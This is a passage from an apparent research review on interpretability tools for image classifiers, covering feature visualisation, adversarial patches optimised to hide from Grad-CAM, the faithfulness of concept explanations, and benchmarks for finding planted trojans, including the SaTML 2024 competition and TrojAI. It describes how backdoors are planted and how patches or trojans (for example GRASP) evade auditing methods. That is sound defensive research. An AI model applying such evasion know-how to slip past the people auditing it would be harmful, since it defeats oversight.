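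The feather-and-donut method could be less effective against patches, because most of the image around a patch is a real photograph and the added classifier might treat the whole scene as natural. The method used on ResNet50 is a more serious threat, since successful patches also tend to produce unusually strong responses. Both methods require someone to alter the network, so they matter to an outside auditor but much less to researchers examining a classifier they trained themselves.

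Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined an unaltered GoogLeNet. They made a visualisation for each class and compared the activity it caused in every layer with the activity caused by photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In many middle layers, a visualisation of a cat and a photograph of a cat thus caused activity no more similar than photographs of a cat and a pizza did.

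Some of this difference may come from what a visualisation leaves out. Photographs of cats often share sofas, carpets and other things that affect the middle layers but don't help to identify a cat, so even a picture containing only the relevant features would score below 1. But such a picture should still share object parts with the photographs, and a score near 0 suggests that the visualisation mostly doesn't share them in the middle layers.

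This test used class scores, so it is closer to patch experiments than the human studies are, and researchers could easily repeat it with patches. It also suggests caution about SNAFUE, which matches patches to photographs using only the layer just before the class scores. Two pictures could produce similar activations in that layer even if earlier layers processed them very differently.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can learn from a maximum. Suppose a unit's response depends only on the amount of chrome in a picture, $x$, from 0 to 1. Both $x$ and $x^{20}$ rise from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, so their visualisations would be identical. But at $x = 0.9$ the first gives 0.9 and the second about 0.12, and at $x = 0.5$ the first gives 0.5 and the second almost 0.

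The proof covers much more complicated functions, including neural networks. Someone who knows only where a function is highest and lowest, and its values there, can always guess the midpoint of those two values for every other input. For most of the types of function considered, no method of interpreting the visualisation is guaranteed to do better.

The proof also applies to patches, because even a perfect optimiser finds only a maximum. But it concerns guarantees, and real networks may be easier to interpret than the worst case. Participants in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues did much better than chance with synthetic images, so the images evidently contained useful information about those units. An experimenter can also learn more than the proof assumes by testing a patch at different sizes and strengths. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network,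 not to confirm a hypothesis, and combining them with dataset images. They add that people can also manipulate explanations based on natural images.

### Patches that hide from Grad-CAM

If someone adds a patch to a photograph and the classifier's answer changes, the patch must be the cause. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash used this fact to test saliency maps in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018). They reasoned that a reliable map for the wrong answer should highlight the patch, and tried to make patches that Grad-CAM would not highlight.

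Grad-CAM starts with the responses $A^k_{ij}$ of each filter $k$ at each position $(i, j)$ in a late layer. It averages the gradient of the class logit over all $Z$ positions to get one weight per filter, then adds up the weighted responses at each position and discards negative totals:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad G_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

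Enlarging the result to the size of the photograph gives the map. Subramanya and colleagues scaled each map so that its values added up to 1, and called the result $\hat{G}$. They then optimised a patch $z$ to minimise

$$L(\tilde{x}, t) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \hat{G}_{ij}\, m_{ij}$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the photograph with the patch, $t$ is the target class and $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The first part rewards the wrong answer, and the second penalises any part of the map that falls on the patch.

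Each photograph had its own optimised patch, which covered 8.2% of the image and, in most experiments, was in a top corner away from the main object. The table shows how much of the map fell on the patch and how often the classifier gave the target class. GAIN is a network trained with labelled object outlines to produce better Grad-CAM maps.

| Network | Map on ordinary patch (%) | Map on hidden patch (%) | Success of ordinary patch (%) | Success of hidden patch (%) |
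|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 76.3 | 6.8 | 99.98 | 77.9 |
| ResNet34 | 61.9 | 8.2 | 100 | 90.3 |
| DenseNet121 | 71.3 | 5.3 | 99.9 | 93.6 |
| GAIN | 37.9 | 3.2 | 94.3 | 94.7 |

A map spread evenly over the image would put 8.2% on the patch, so the hidden patches received no more than that. Hiding the patches made them less successful on three of the networks, with the largest drop on VGG19. Subramanya and colleagues also made patches that produced a more even map, so that an unusually blank corner wouldn't attract attention.

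Selvaraju and colleagues had described their Grad-CAM maps as robust to adversarial images. That may be true of attacks that aren't designed to fool the map, since Grad-CAM located the ordinary patches well on average. The gradient maps of Karmon and colleagues did worse, mostly missing patches that weren't designed to be hidden.

However, Grad-CAM maps sometimes missed even ordinary patches. Subramanya and colleagues made universal patches for 20 target classes on GAIN. The ordinary patch for "bus" worked on 92.6% of the images, yet almost none of the map fell on it. The one for "plant" worked on 98.7%, with 1.1% of the map on it. A blank area on a Grad-CAM map therefore isn't necessarily unimportant, even when there is no reason to suspect deception.

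The averaging step can cause this in a network like VGG19. Suppose the layer has 196 positions, and a filter's gradient is +195 at the corner position with the patch and −1 everywhere else. The average is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the filter zero weight, although a strong response in that corner would greatly raise the target logit.

ResNet34 needs a different explanation because it averages its final grid before computing the logits, which makes a filter's gradient the same at every position. A Grad-CAM map of the last layer therefore shows which cells contribute positive evidence for the class. A patch hidden from the map could still work by creating evidence in cells it doesn't cover, since each cell responds to a wide area of the photograph. It could also lower the logits of rival classes, which a map for the target class doesn't show. If the evidence is in other cells, the map is accurate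 for the grid and is misleading only when laid over the photograph.

Removing parts of the image gives a better indication of the cause. To make an occlusion map, researchers slide a small black square over the picture and record how much the class score falls at each position. On GAIN, 80.4% of the map fell on the patch when the patch was ordinary, and 31.6% when it was designed to evade Grad-CAM. Subramanya and colleagues present this as evidence that their patches also evade a second method. But 31.6% is almost four times the patch's share of the image area, so many of these patches should still stand out. Covering the whole patch would reveal even more, because the rest of the photograph is unchanged and the classifier would probably return to its original answer.

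### Are concept explanations faithful?

A saliency map shows only which parts of an image influenced the answer. Concept-based explanations try to state which recognisable things led to the answer and how much each one counted. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes. Kumar and Ahuja tested seven methods that find concepts without a list from people, and concluded that none produced faithful explanations.

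Their test checks whether the network's scores can be worked out from the explanation. Each method provides a set of concepts for every class and an importance for each concept. If $P_k$ is the strength of concept $k$ in a photograph and $\alpha_{c,k}$ its importance for class $c$, the predicted logit is

$$\hat{S}_c = \sum_k \alpha_{c,k} P_k$$

For example, if chrome has strength 2 and importance 3, and slots have strength 1 and importance 4, the explanation predicts a "toaster" logit of 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. Kumar and Ahuja compare such predictions with the network's output for all classes. One of their measures is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If the network gives "toaster" 70% and "microwave" 30%, but the explanation implies 100% and 0%, the error is 0.3.

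They checked the test with explanations of known quality. The network's own final weights gave an error of zero, as expected, and random concepts with random importances gave 0.883. An earlier measure had failed this kind of check. It gave a perfect score to explanations with random importances because it never used the importances.

Each method found five concepts per class for a ResNet50 that sorted photographs into the categories of Caltech-101, a standard set of object pictures. A sparse autoencoder, which describes a network's activity as a combination of a few active components, had the lowest error, at 0.195. The other errors ranged from 0.384 to 0.932, and three methods did about as badly as random explanations or worse.

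Five of the seven methods nevertheless implied the same top class as the network for more than 90% of the photographs. Matching the top class is enough to reproduce the network's answer, but not to study patches, which work by changing the relative scores of the classes. An explanation that correctly implies "bee" may still be quite wrong about how close the network's score for "fly" was.

The test applies only to the final layer and requires a simple weighted sum, so it might reject an explanation that names the right concepts but measures them badly. Kumar and Ahuja didn't apply it to network dissection or to concept activation vectors made from chosen examples. Their concern about methods that rely on labelled concepts is instead that a fixed list may leave out important parts of what the network computes.

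They think the errors arise partly because most of the methods find the concepts for each class using only photographs of that class. The concepts for "fly" would come from photographs of flies, and may describe the network's activity poorly when the photograph shows a bee. This could make them unreliable for explaining why a patch causes the network to classify a bee as a fly.

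## Do patches help people find faults planted in a classifier?

When a patch suggests that coloured circles make a classifier confuse bees with flies, researchers have no known answer to check this against. They can create a case with a known answer by planting a fault, called a trojan. To do this, they train a network to output a chosen class whenever a certain feature, called the trigger, appears. They then give people an explanation of the network and test whether those people can identify the trigger.

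A network with a trojan passes its tests if none of the test photographs contains the trigger. Many unknown faults in ordinary networks are also hard to find because the test photographs don't contain what sets them off. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and colleagues therefore used trojans to compare nine methods of producing images, including patches, that show what a network responds to.

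### Twelve faults in one network

The researchers planted three types of fault in a ResNet50. They altered a small share of the images or labels in the ImageNet training set, then trained the network for two more passes through the set.

For the patch trojans, the researchers inserted a picture 64 pixels wide into 1 in every 3,000 training images and changed those images' labels to the target class. They varied the picture's colours, added noise and blurred its edges so that the network couldn't just learn to respond to a sharp-edged square. For the style trojans, they used style transfer, which gives an image the colours and textures of another picture but keeps the original image's content.

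The natural-feature trojans left the images unchanged. For example, the researchers used a pretrained detector to find photographs that already contained a fork, then relabelled some of them "cicada", about 1 in every 1,500 training images. They think this type may be the most realistic of the three, because any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with food in much the same way.

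Half of the patch and style trojans work only on one source class. Whenever the researchers added a green star to a wallet and relabelled the image "orangutan", they also added a green star to an image of something else and kept its label. The network therefore had to learn the combination of star and wallet.

The success rate in the table measures how often each trojan worked on validation photographs.

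| Trigger | Type | Source class | Target class | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any | Bullfrog | 95.8 |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any | Albatross | 93.3 |
| Green star | Patch | Wallet | Orangutan | 98.0 |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolf | Goose | 92.0 |
| Jaguar | Style | Any | Vizsla | 98.1 |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any | Ice cream | 100 |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy bank | Ruler | 96.0 |
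| Wood grain | Style | Ladle | Capuchin | 82.0 |
| Fork | Natural feature | Any | Cicada | 30.8 |
| Apple | Natural feature | Any | Bucket | 38.7 |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Any | Cellphone | 37.2 |
| Donut | Natural feature | Any | Spoonbill | 42.8 |

Accuracy on clean photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary test would hardly have shown that anything was wrong.

### Nine ways of showing the trigger

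Three of the nine methods have come up already: pixel-level patches, feature-level patches made by optimising BigGAN's internal state, and SNAFUE, which looks for natural photographs similar to feature-level patches. A fourth optimises BigGAN's weights instead, so that the generator can produce many different patches for the same target.

TABOR, a 2019 method for reconstructing triggers, optimises a pattern to produce the target class and penalises large patterns. Its designers had recovered triggers of a few pixels but had difficulty with larger and more complex ones.

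The other four methods are versions of feature visualisation. Two visualise the target class's logit, and two visualise ten neurons in the layer before it. To choose these neurons, Casper and colleagues doubled each neuron's activity in turn and measured how much the target logit rose. In each pair, one method builds the image from waves of different frequencies (the Fourier version) and the other uses a small pattern-producing network (the CPPN version).

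The researchers gave every method the correct target class. For trojans limited to one source class, they also optimised the patches on photographs of that class. An auditor wouldn't normally have this information and might have to examine all 1,000 classes.

The researchers made 100 pictures per trojan with each method and kept the ten with the best loss. They then surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw pictures from a single method, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine methods. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options resembled the trigger in colour or meaning. With 100 people per group, the standard error at the guessing rate is about 3.3 percentage points, so a group's score below about 19% on a single trojan is hard to distinguish from guessing.

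The table gives the order in which the methods finished, averaged over all 12 trojans.

| Method | Place among the nine |
|---|---|
| Feature-level patch, changing BigGAN's internal state | Top four |
| Feature-level patch, changing BigGAN's weights | Top four |
| SNAFUE | Top four |
| Visualisation of the target class, CPPN | Top four |
| Pixel-level patch | Fifth or sixth |
| Visualisation of inner neurons, CPPN | Fifth or sixth |
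| Visualisation of the target class, Fourier | Bottom three |
| Visualisation of inner neurons, Fourier | Bottom three |
| TABOR | Bottom three |

None of the nine methods helped people choose the right trigger more than half the time. The group that saw all nine methods together scored highest, at 49%, but its lead over the best single methods was not statistically significant. No method worked for the style trojans.

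Feature-level patches beat pixel-level patches, which is good evidence that drawing with a generator makes patches easier to read. But it doesn't show that patches are better than other optimised pictures. The CPPN visualisation of the target class was also in the top four, although it uses no scenes, while the Fourier visualisation of the same logit was in the bottom three. How a picture was drawn therefore mattered at least as much as whether it was optimised as a patch.

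Casper and colleagues chose triggers that most people would know, which probably helped the methods that produce images of recognisable things. BigGAN might do much worse with a trigger unlike anything in ImageNet.

Visualising inner neurons worked less well than visualising the class itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through activity across many neurons, and that many of the pictures showed features unrelated to the trojan.

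SNAFUE can fail even when its collection of photographs contains the trigger. In a separate test, the researchers added the four patch triggers to the collection, and SNAFUE included the right one among its ten pictures in only two of the four cases.

People had to choose an answer, so a method could score slightly above 12.5% without anybody recognising the trigger. TABOR's pictures were essentially noise, but Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise sometimes looked more like the right option than the wrong ones.

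The researchers also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, which matched the pictures to the eight options by similarity. People did better than CLIP and were more consistent. This result is a reason to be cautious about earlier experiments in which classifiers judged what a patch looked like.

### Saliency maps with the trigger in view

Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on an easier task, highlighting the patch trigger in a photograph that already contained one. They ran the tests on 100 photographs, using a ResNet50 and a VGG19 with the same patch trojans.

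They scored each map by its correlation with a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. For comparison, they scored a simple edge detector, which marks places where the image changes sharply. The edge detector doesn't use the network, so if a map scores no higher, there is little reason to think it has located the fault.

Occlusion was the only one of the 16 methods that consistently beat it. Five others did somewhat better than it on average: plain saliency, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling.

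All of these except plain saliency work by changing the image and observing the result. Of the ten methods based on gradients, only plain saliency beat the edge detector on average. These results fit the earlier findings that gradient maps often miss a patch that caused an error, and that occlusion still partly reveals patches designed not to show up in Grad-CAM.

The scoring may be too strict, because a network doesn't have to use the whole trigger. A trigger 64 pixels wide covers about 8% of a 224-pixel image. If the network responded only to the half of the smiley containing the eyes, a map that highlighted exactly that half would have a correlation of only 0.69 with the whole trigger. But the edge detector was scored the same way, so this doesn't explain why so many methods failed to beat it.

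The results agree with earlier work that Casper and colleagues cite. In *Auditing Visualizations* (2022), Denain and Steinhardt compared explanations of normal and faulty networks and concluded that anomalous behaviour is hard to detect with transparency methods. Their test requires training several networks, while the trojan benchmark needs only one.

Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis methods "do more with less", since they produced useful pictures without access to the trigger. That reasonably describes the two tasks, but the scores can't be compared, because one is a correlation between two maps and the other is the share of people who chose the right answer.

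### The 2024 competition

The benchmark became the basis of a public competition, which ran from September 2023 to March 2024. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four featured entries. Each team submitted ten pictures or captions for each of the 12 trojans. The organisers again surveyed 100 people, and the score to beat was 49%.

Yun and colleagues set a new record with a revised version of the method that adjusts BigGAN's weights. They optimised the generator to make patches that cause the classifier to predict the target class but don't look like it. They also used a clean network to find which classes the faulty network had begun to confuse with the target, and selected patches accordingly.

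According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, Moore and colleagues came second with Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion (FEUD). FEUD first optimises a patch, with penalties for resembling the target class and for low contrast. A CLIP model then describes the patch in words, and a diffusion model redraws it from the original patch and the description.

Angus Nicolson's TextCAVs finished third. It produces a list of words instead of pictures, and is a version of the concept activation vector that doesn't need example images. A trained linear layer $W$ converts CLIP's representation $e_t$ of a word $t$ into a direction in the classifier's internal activity $h$. The sensitivity of class $c$ to the word is then

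$$s_c(t) = (W e_t) \cdot \nabla_h S_c$$

Nicolson calculated each word's sensitivity for both the faulty network and a clean one, and ranked the words by the difference. Suppose that "boxing gloves" has a sensitivity of 8 for the class "punching bag" in both networks, while "potted plant" has 3 in the faulty network and 0 in the clean one. The plant would rank above the gloves because its difference is 3 and theirs is 0, even though the gloves score higher in the faulty network.

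Tagade and Rumbelow finished fourth with Prototype Generation. They optimised pixels directly with few constraints, to avoid pictures that look sensible but don't reflect what the network has learned. They also rewarded variety. Maximising the logit tended to bring out a class's strong natural features and hide the trojan, so they used a different objective, but the problem was still visible in their results.

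*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports FEUD's results for each trojan. The table shows shortened versions of the CLIP model's descriptions and how many participants chose the right trigger.

| Trigger | What the description mentioned | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | A yellow object with a face | 82 |
| Clownfish | A clownfish in water | 92 |
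| Green star | A green star | 45 |
| Strawberry | A bitten piece of fruit | 17 |
| Jaguar style | A dog on grass with a toy | 13 |
| Elephant-skin style | A plate of food with a banana | 5 |
| Jellybean style | A dog in a basket with a cake | 27 |
| Wood-grain style | Birds on a branch | 5 |
| Fork | A fork on a plate | 85 |
| Apple | A hand holding a blue and green object | 3 |
| Sandwich | A hamburger with lettuce and tomato | 88 |
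| Donut | Three donuts in a bag | 76 |

People were right about 45% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by type of trojan. It was 59% for patch trojans, 63% for natural-feature trojans and 12.5% for style trojans, which is the rate expected from guessing. For the apple trojan, only 3% chose correctly, so the pictures seem to have misled people.

The strength of a trojan doesn't explain these differences. The elephant-skin trojan worked on every photograph, while the fork trojan worked on fewer than a third, yet people identified the fork far more often. The small size of patches can't fully explain the failure on styles either, because feature visualisations fill the image and also failed. Casper and colleagues suggest that stylistic triggers may be too hard for people to interpret, at least with current methods.

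Some of FEUD's descriptions may show what the network had learned from ordinary photographs. The description for "vizsla", a breed of dog, mentions a dog, and the one for "ice cream" mentions a plate of food. The optimiser may have found genuine features of these classes more easily than the planted style, despite the penalty for resembling the target.

### Four secret triggers

The organisers had also planted four natural-feature trojans whose triggers they kept secret. Contestants knew the target classes and could use any method to find the triggers. They had no list of options to choose from, so a correct answer was much less likely to be a lucky guess than in the survey.

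| Method | Lawn mower | Drum | Coho salmon | Punching bag | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True trigger | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves | 1 |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree | 3 |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant | 3 |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | 4 |
| Yun and colleagues' generator | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot | 4 |

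These results are impressive given how weak the trojans were. Their success rates ranged from 17.6% for the chair to 40.0% for the potted plant. But specialists made the guesses using their own methods, so the results don't show how well an ordinary user would do.

Hieu Minh Nguyen, who used SNAFUE, answered "boxing gloves" for the punching bag and "barrel" for the drum. Both guesses about the trojans were wrong, but the network may still use these features, since photographs of punching bags often show boxing gloves and a barrel is shaped much like a drum. A test based on planted faults counts any other feature as a mistake, even one that the network uses.

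Only two methods identified all four triggers, and both compared the faulty network with a clean one. An auditor who receives a finished classifier from someone else may have no clean network to compare it with. In the competition, similar clean networks were unusually easy to obtain because the faulty one was a standard ResNet50 with a little extra training. One of the two methods, TextCAVs, doesn't make patches, so only the other method's result is evidence for patches.

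Prototype Generation and FEUD each found three of the triggers, apparently without a clean network for comparison. The comparison was therefore helpful but not essential, though five entries are too few to measure how much it helped.

### Searching without knowing the target

In 2019, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, began TrojAI, a larger programme to find planted faults. Its final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. Research teams received collections of clean and faulty networks and had to build programs that could tell them apart.

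One of the two main approaches was trigger inversion, in which an optimiser uses the network's gradients to reconstruct the trigger. When the trigger covers a small area, this is much the same as making an adversarial patch. Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds.

They measured success by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 0.5. In four rounds on image classification, a team from Purdue University and its partners scored between 0.90 and 0.92 using trigger inversion. Two other teams scored between 0.61 and 0.93.

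These scores show that a program can often detect a fault, but not that a person can tell what triggers it. Some detectors classified a network as faulty or not using properties of the reconstructed pattern, such as its size, so nobody had to recognise the pattern.

The teams also had to search without knowing the target class. The K-Arm method optimises triggers for many classes but spends most of its time on those whose trigger is already small or is shrinking quickly. A planted trigger usually shrinks more easily than a pattern for any other class. K-Arm took 62% to 99% less time than two well-known methods that examine every class. In one example, the true target stood out after the first round. In another, the target's trigger was still larger than many others at round five, so a search that stopped early would have missed it.

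A working patch doesn't show that someone planted a fault, because patches work on clean networks too. Ex-Ray, another method from the programme, compares the reconstructed trigger with the features that normally distinguish the source class from the target class. If the two largely overlap, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. This check raised one existing detector's accuracy by 17% to 41%.

An experiment on traffic signs directly tested whether optimising a patch recovers a planted trigger. The researchers placed patches about as large as the triggers on the signs and optimised them to cause a consistent wrong answer, without specifying which wrong answer the trigger produced.

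The researchers then examined the patches that had worked more than 80% of the time on faulty networks. When the source class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches produced the same wrong class as the trigger. When it had no trigger, 18% produced the target class of a trigger planted for another source class. Most of the rediscovered patches also looked similar to the original triggers, in the researchers' own judgement.

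In one case, the planted trigger was a colour filter over the whole image, but a small patch on the sign that looked nothing like the filter caused the same error. The patch showed which classes the network would confuse, but anyone who tried to infer the trigger from the patch's appearance would have been misled.

Reese and colleagues warn that trigger inversion works best when the trigger is small and consistent. It also requires a lot of computation and can fail when several triggers lead to the same class. The person planting the fault can also make it harder to find. One team in the programme developed GRASP, a way of training a trojan so that gradient-based searches miss it while the trigger still works. The trojans in the 2023 benchmark were not designed to evade detection this way.

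### Planted faults and ordinary ones

Casper and colleagues point out that trojans may be much easier to find than ordinary faults, because training tends to link a trojan's trigger to its target unusually strongly. This applies most clearly to the patch and style trojans, which worked at least 82% of the time. The natural-feature trojans were weaker, but each came from deliberately relabelling hundreds of photographs in the same way.

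There were also only 12 trojans, all in the same network. FEUD's scores on them ranged from 3% to 92%, so its average depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. If we treat the 12 trojans as a random sample of possible faults, the standard error of that average is about 11 percentage points. The four-point gap between FEUD's average and the old record of 49% is therefore very weak evidence of which approach would do better on new faults.

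The multiple-choice format could raise or lower the scores. A list of options can suggest an answer people might never have thought of, such as that a vague yellow shape is a smiley. But if the options are similar, even a good picture can score poorly. FEUD's description of the strawberry patch correctly mentioned fruit, yet only 17% of participants chose the strawberry.

Because of these limits, Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much a poor result on the benchmark should count against a method. A good result is easier to interpret, since it shows that people can sometimes use the method to find a real cause of the network's errors.

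Comparing a faulty network with a clean one may help much less with faults that nobody planted. The comparison works for trojans because only one of the two networks has the fault. If a network has learned from ImageNet photographs to associate bikinis with a particular type of skin, a clean network trained on the same photographs will probably have learned the same association, so the comparison will hide it.
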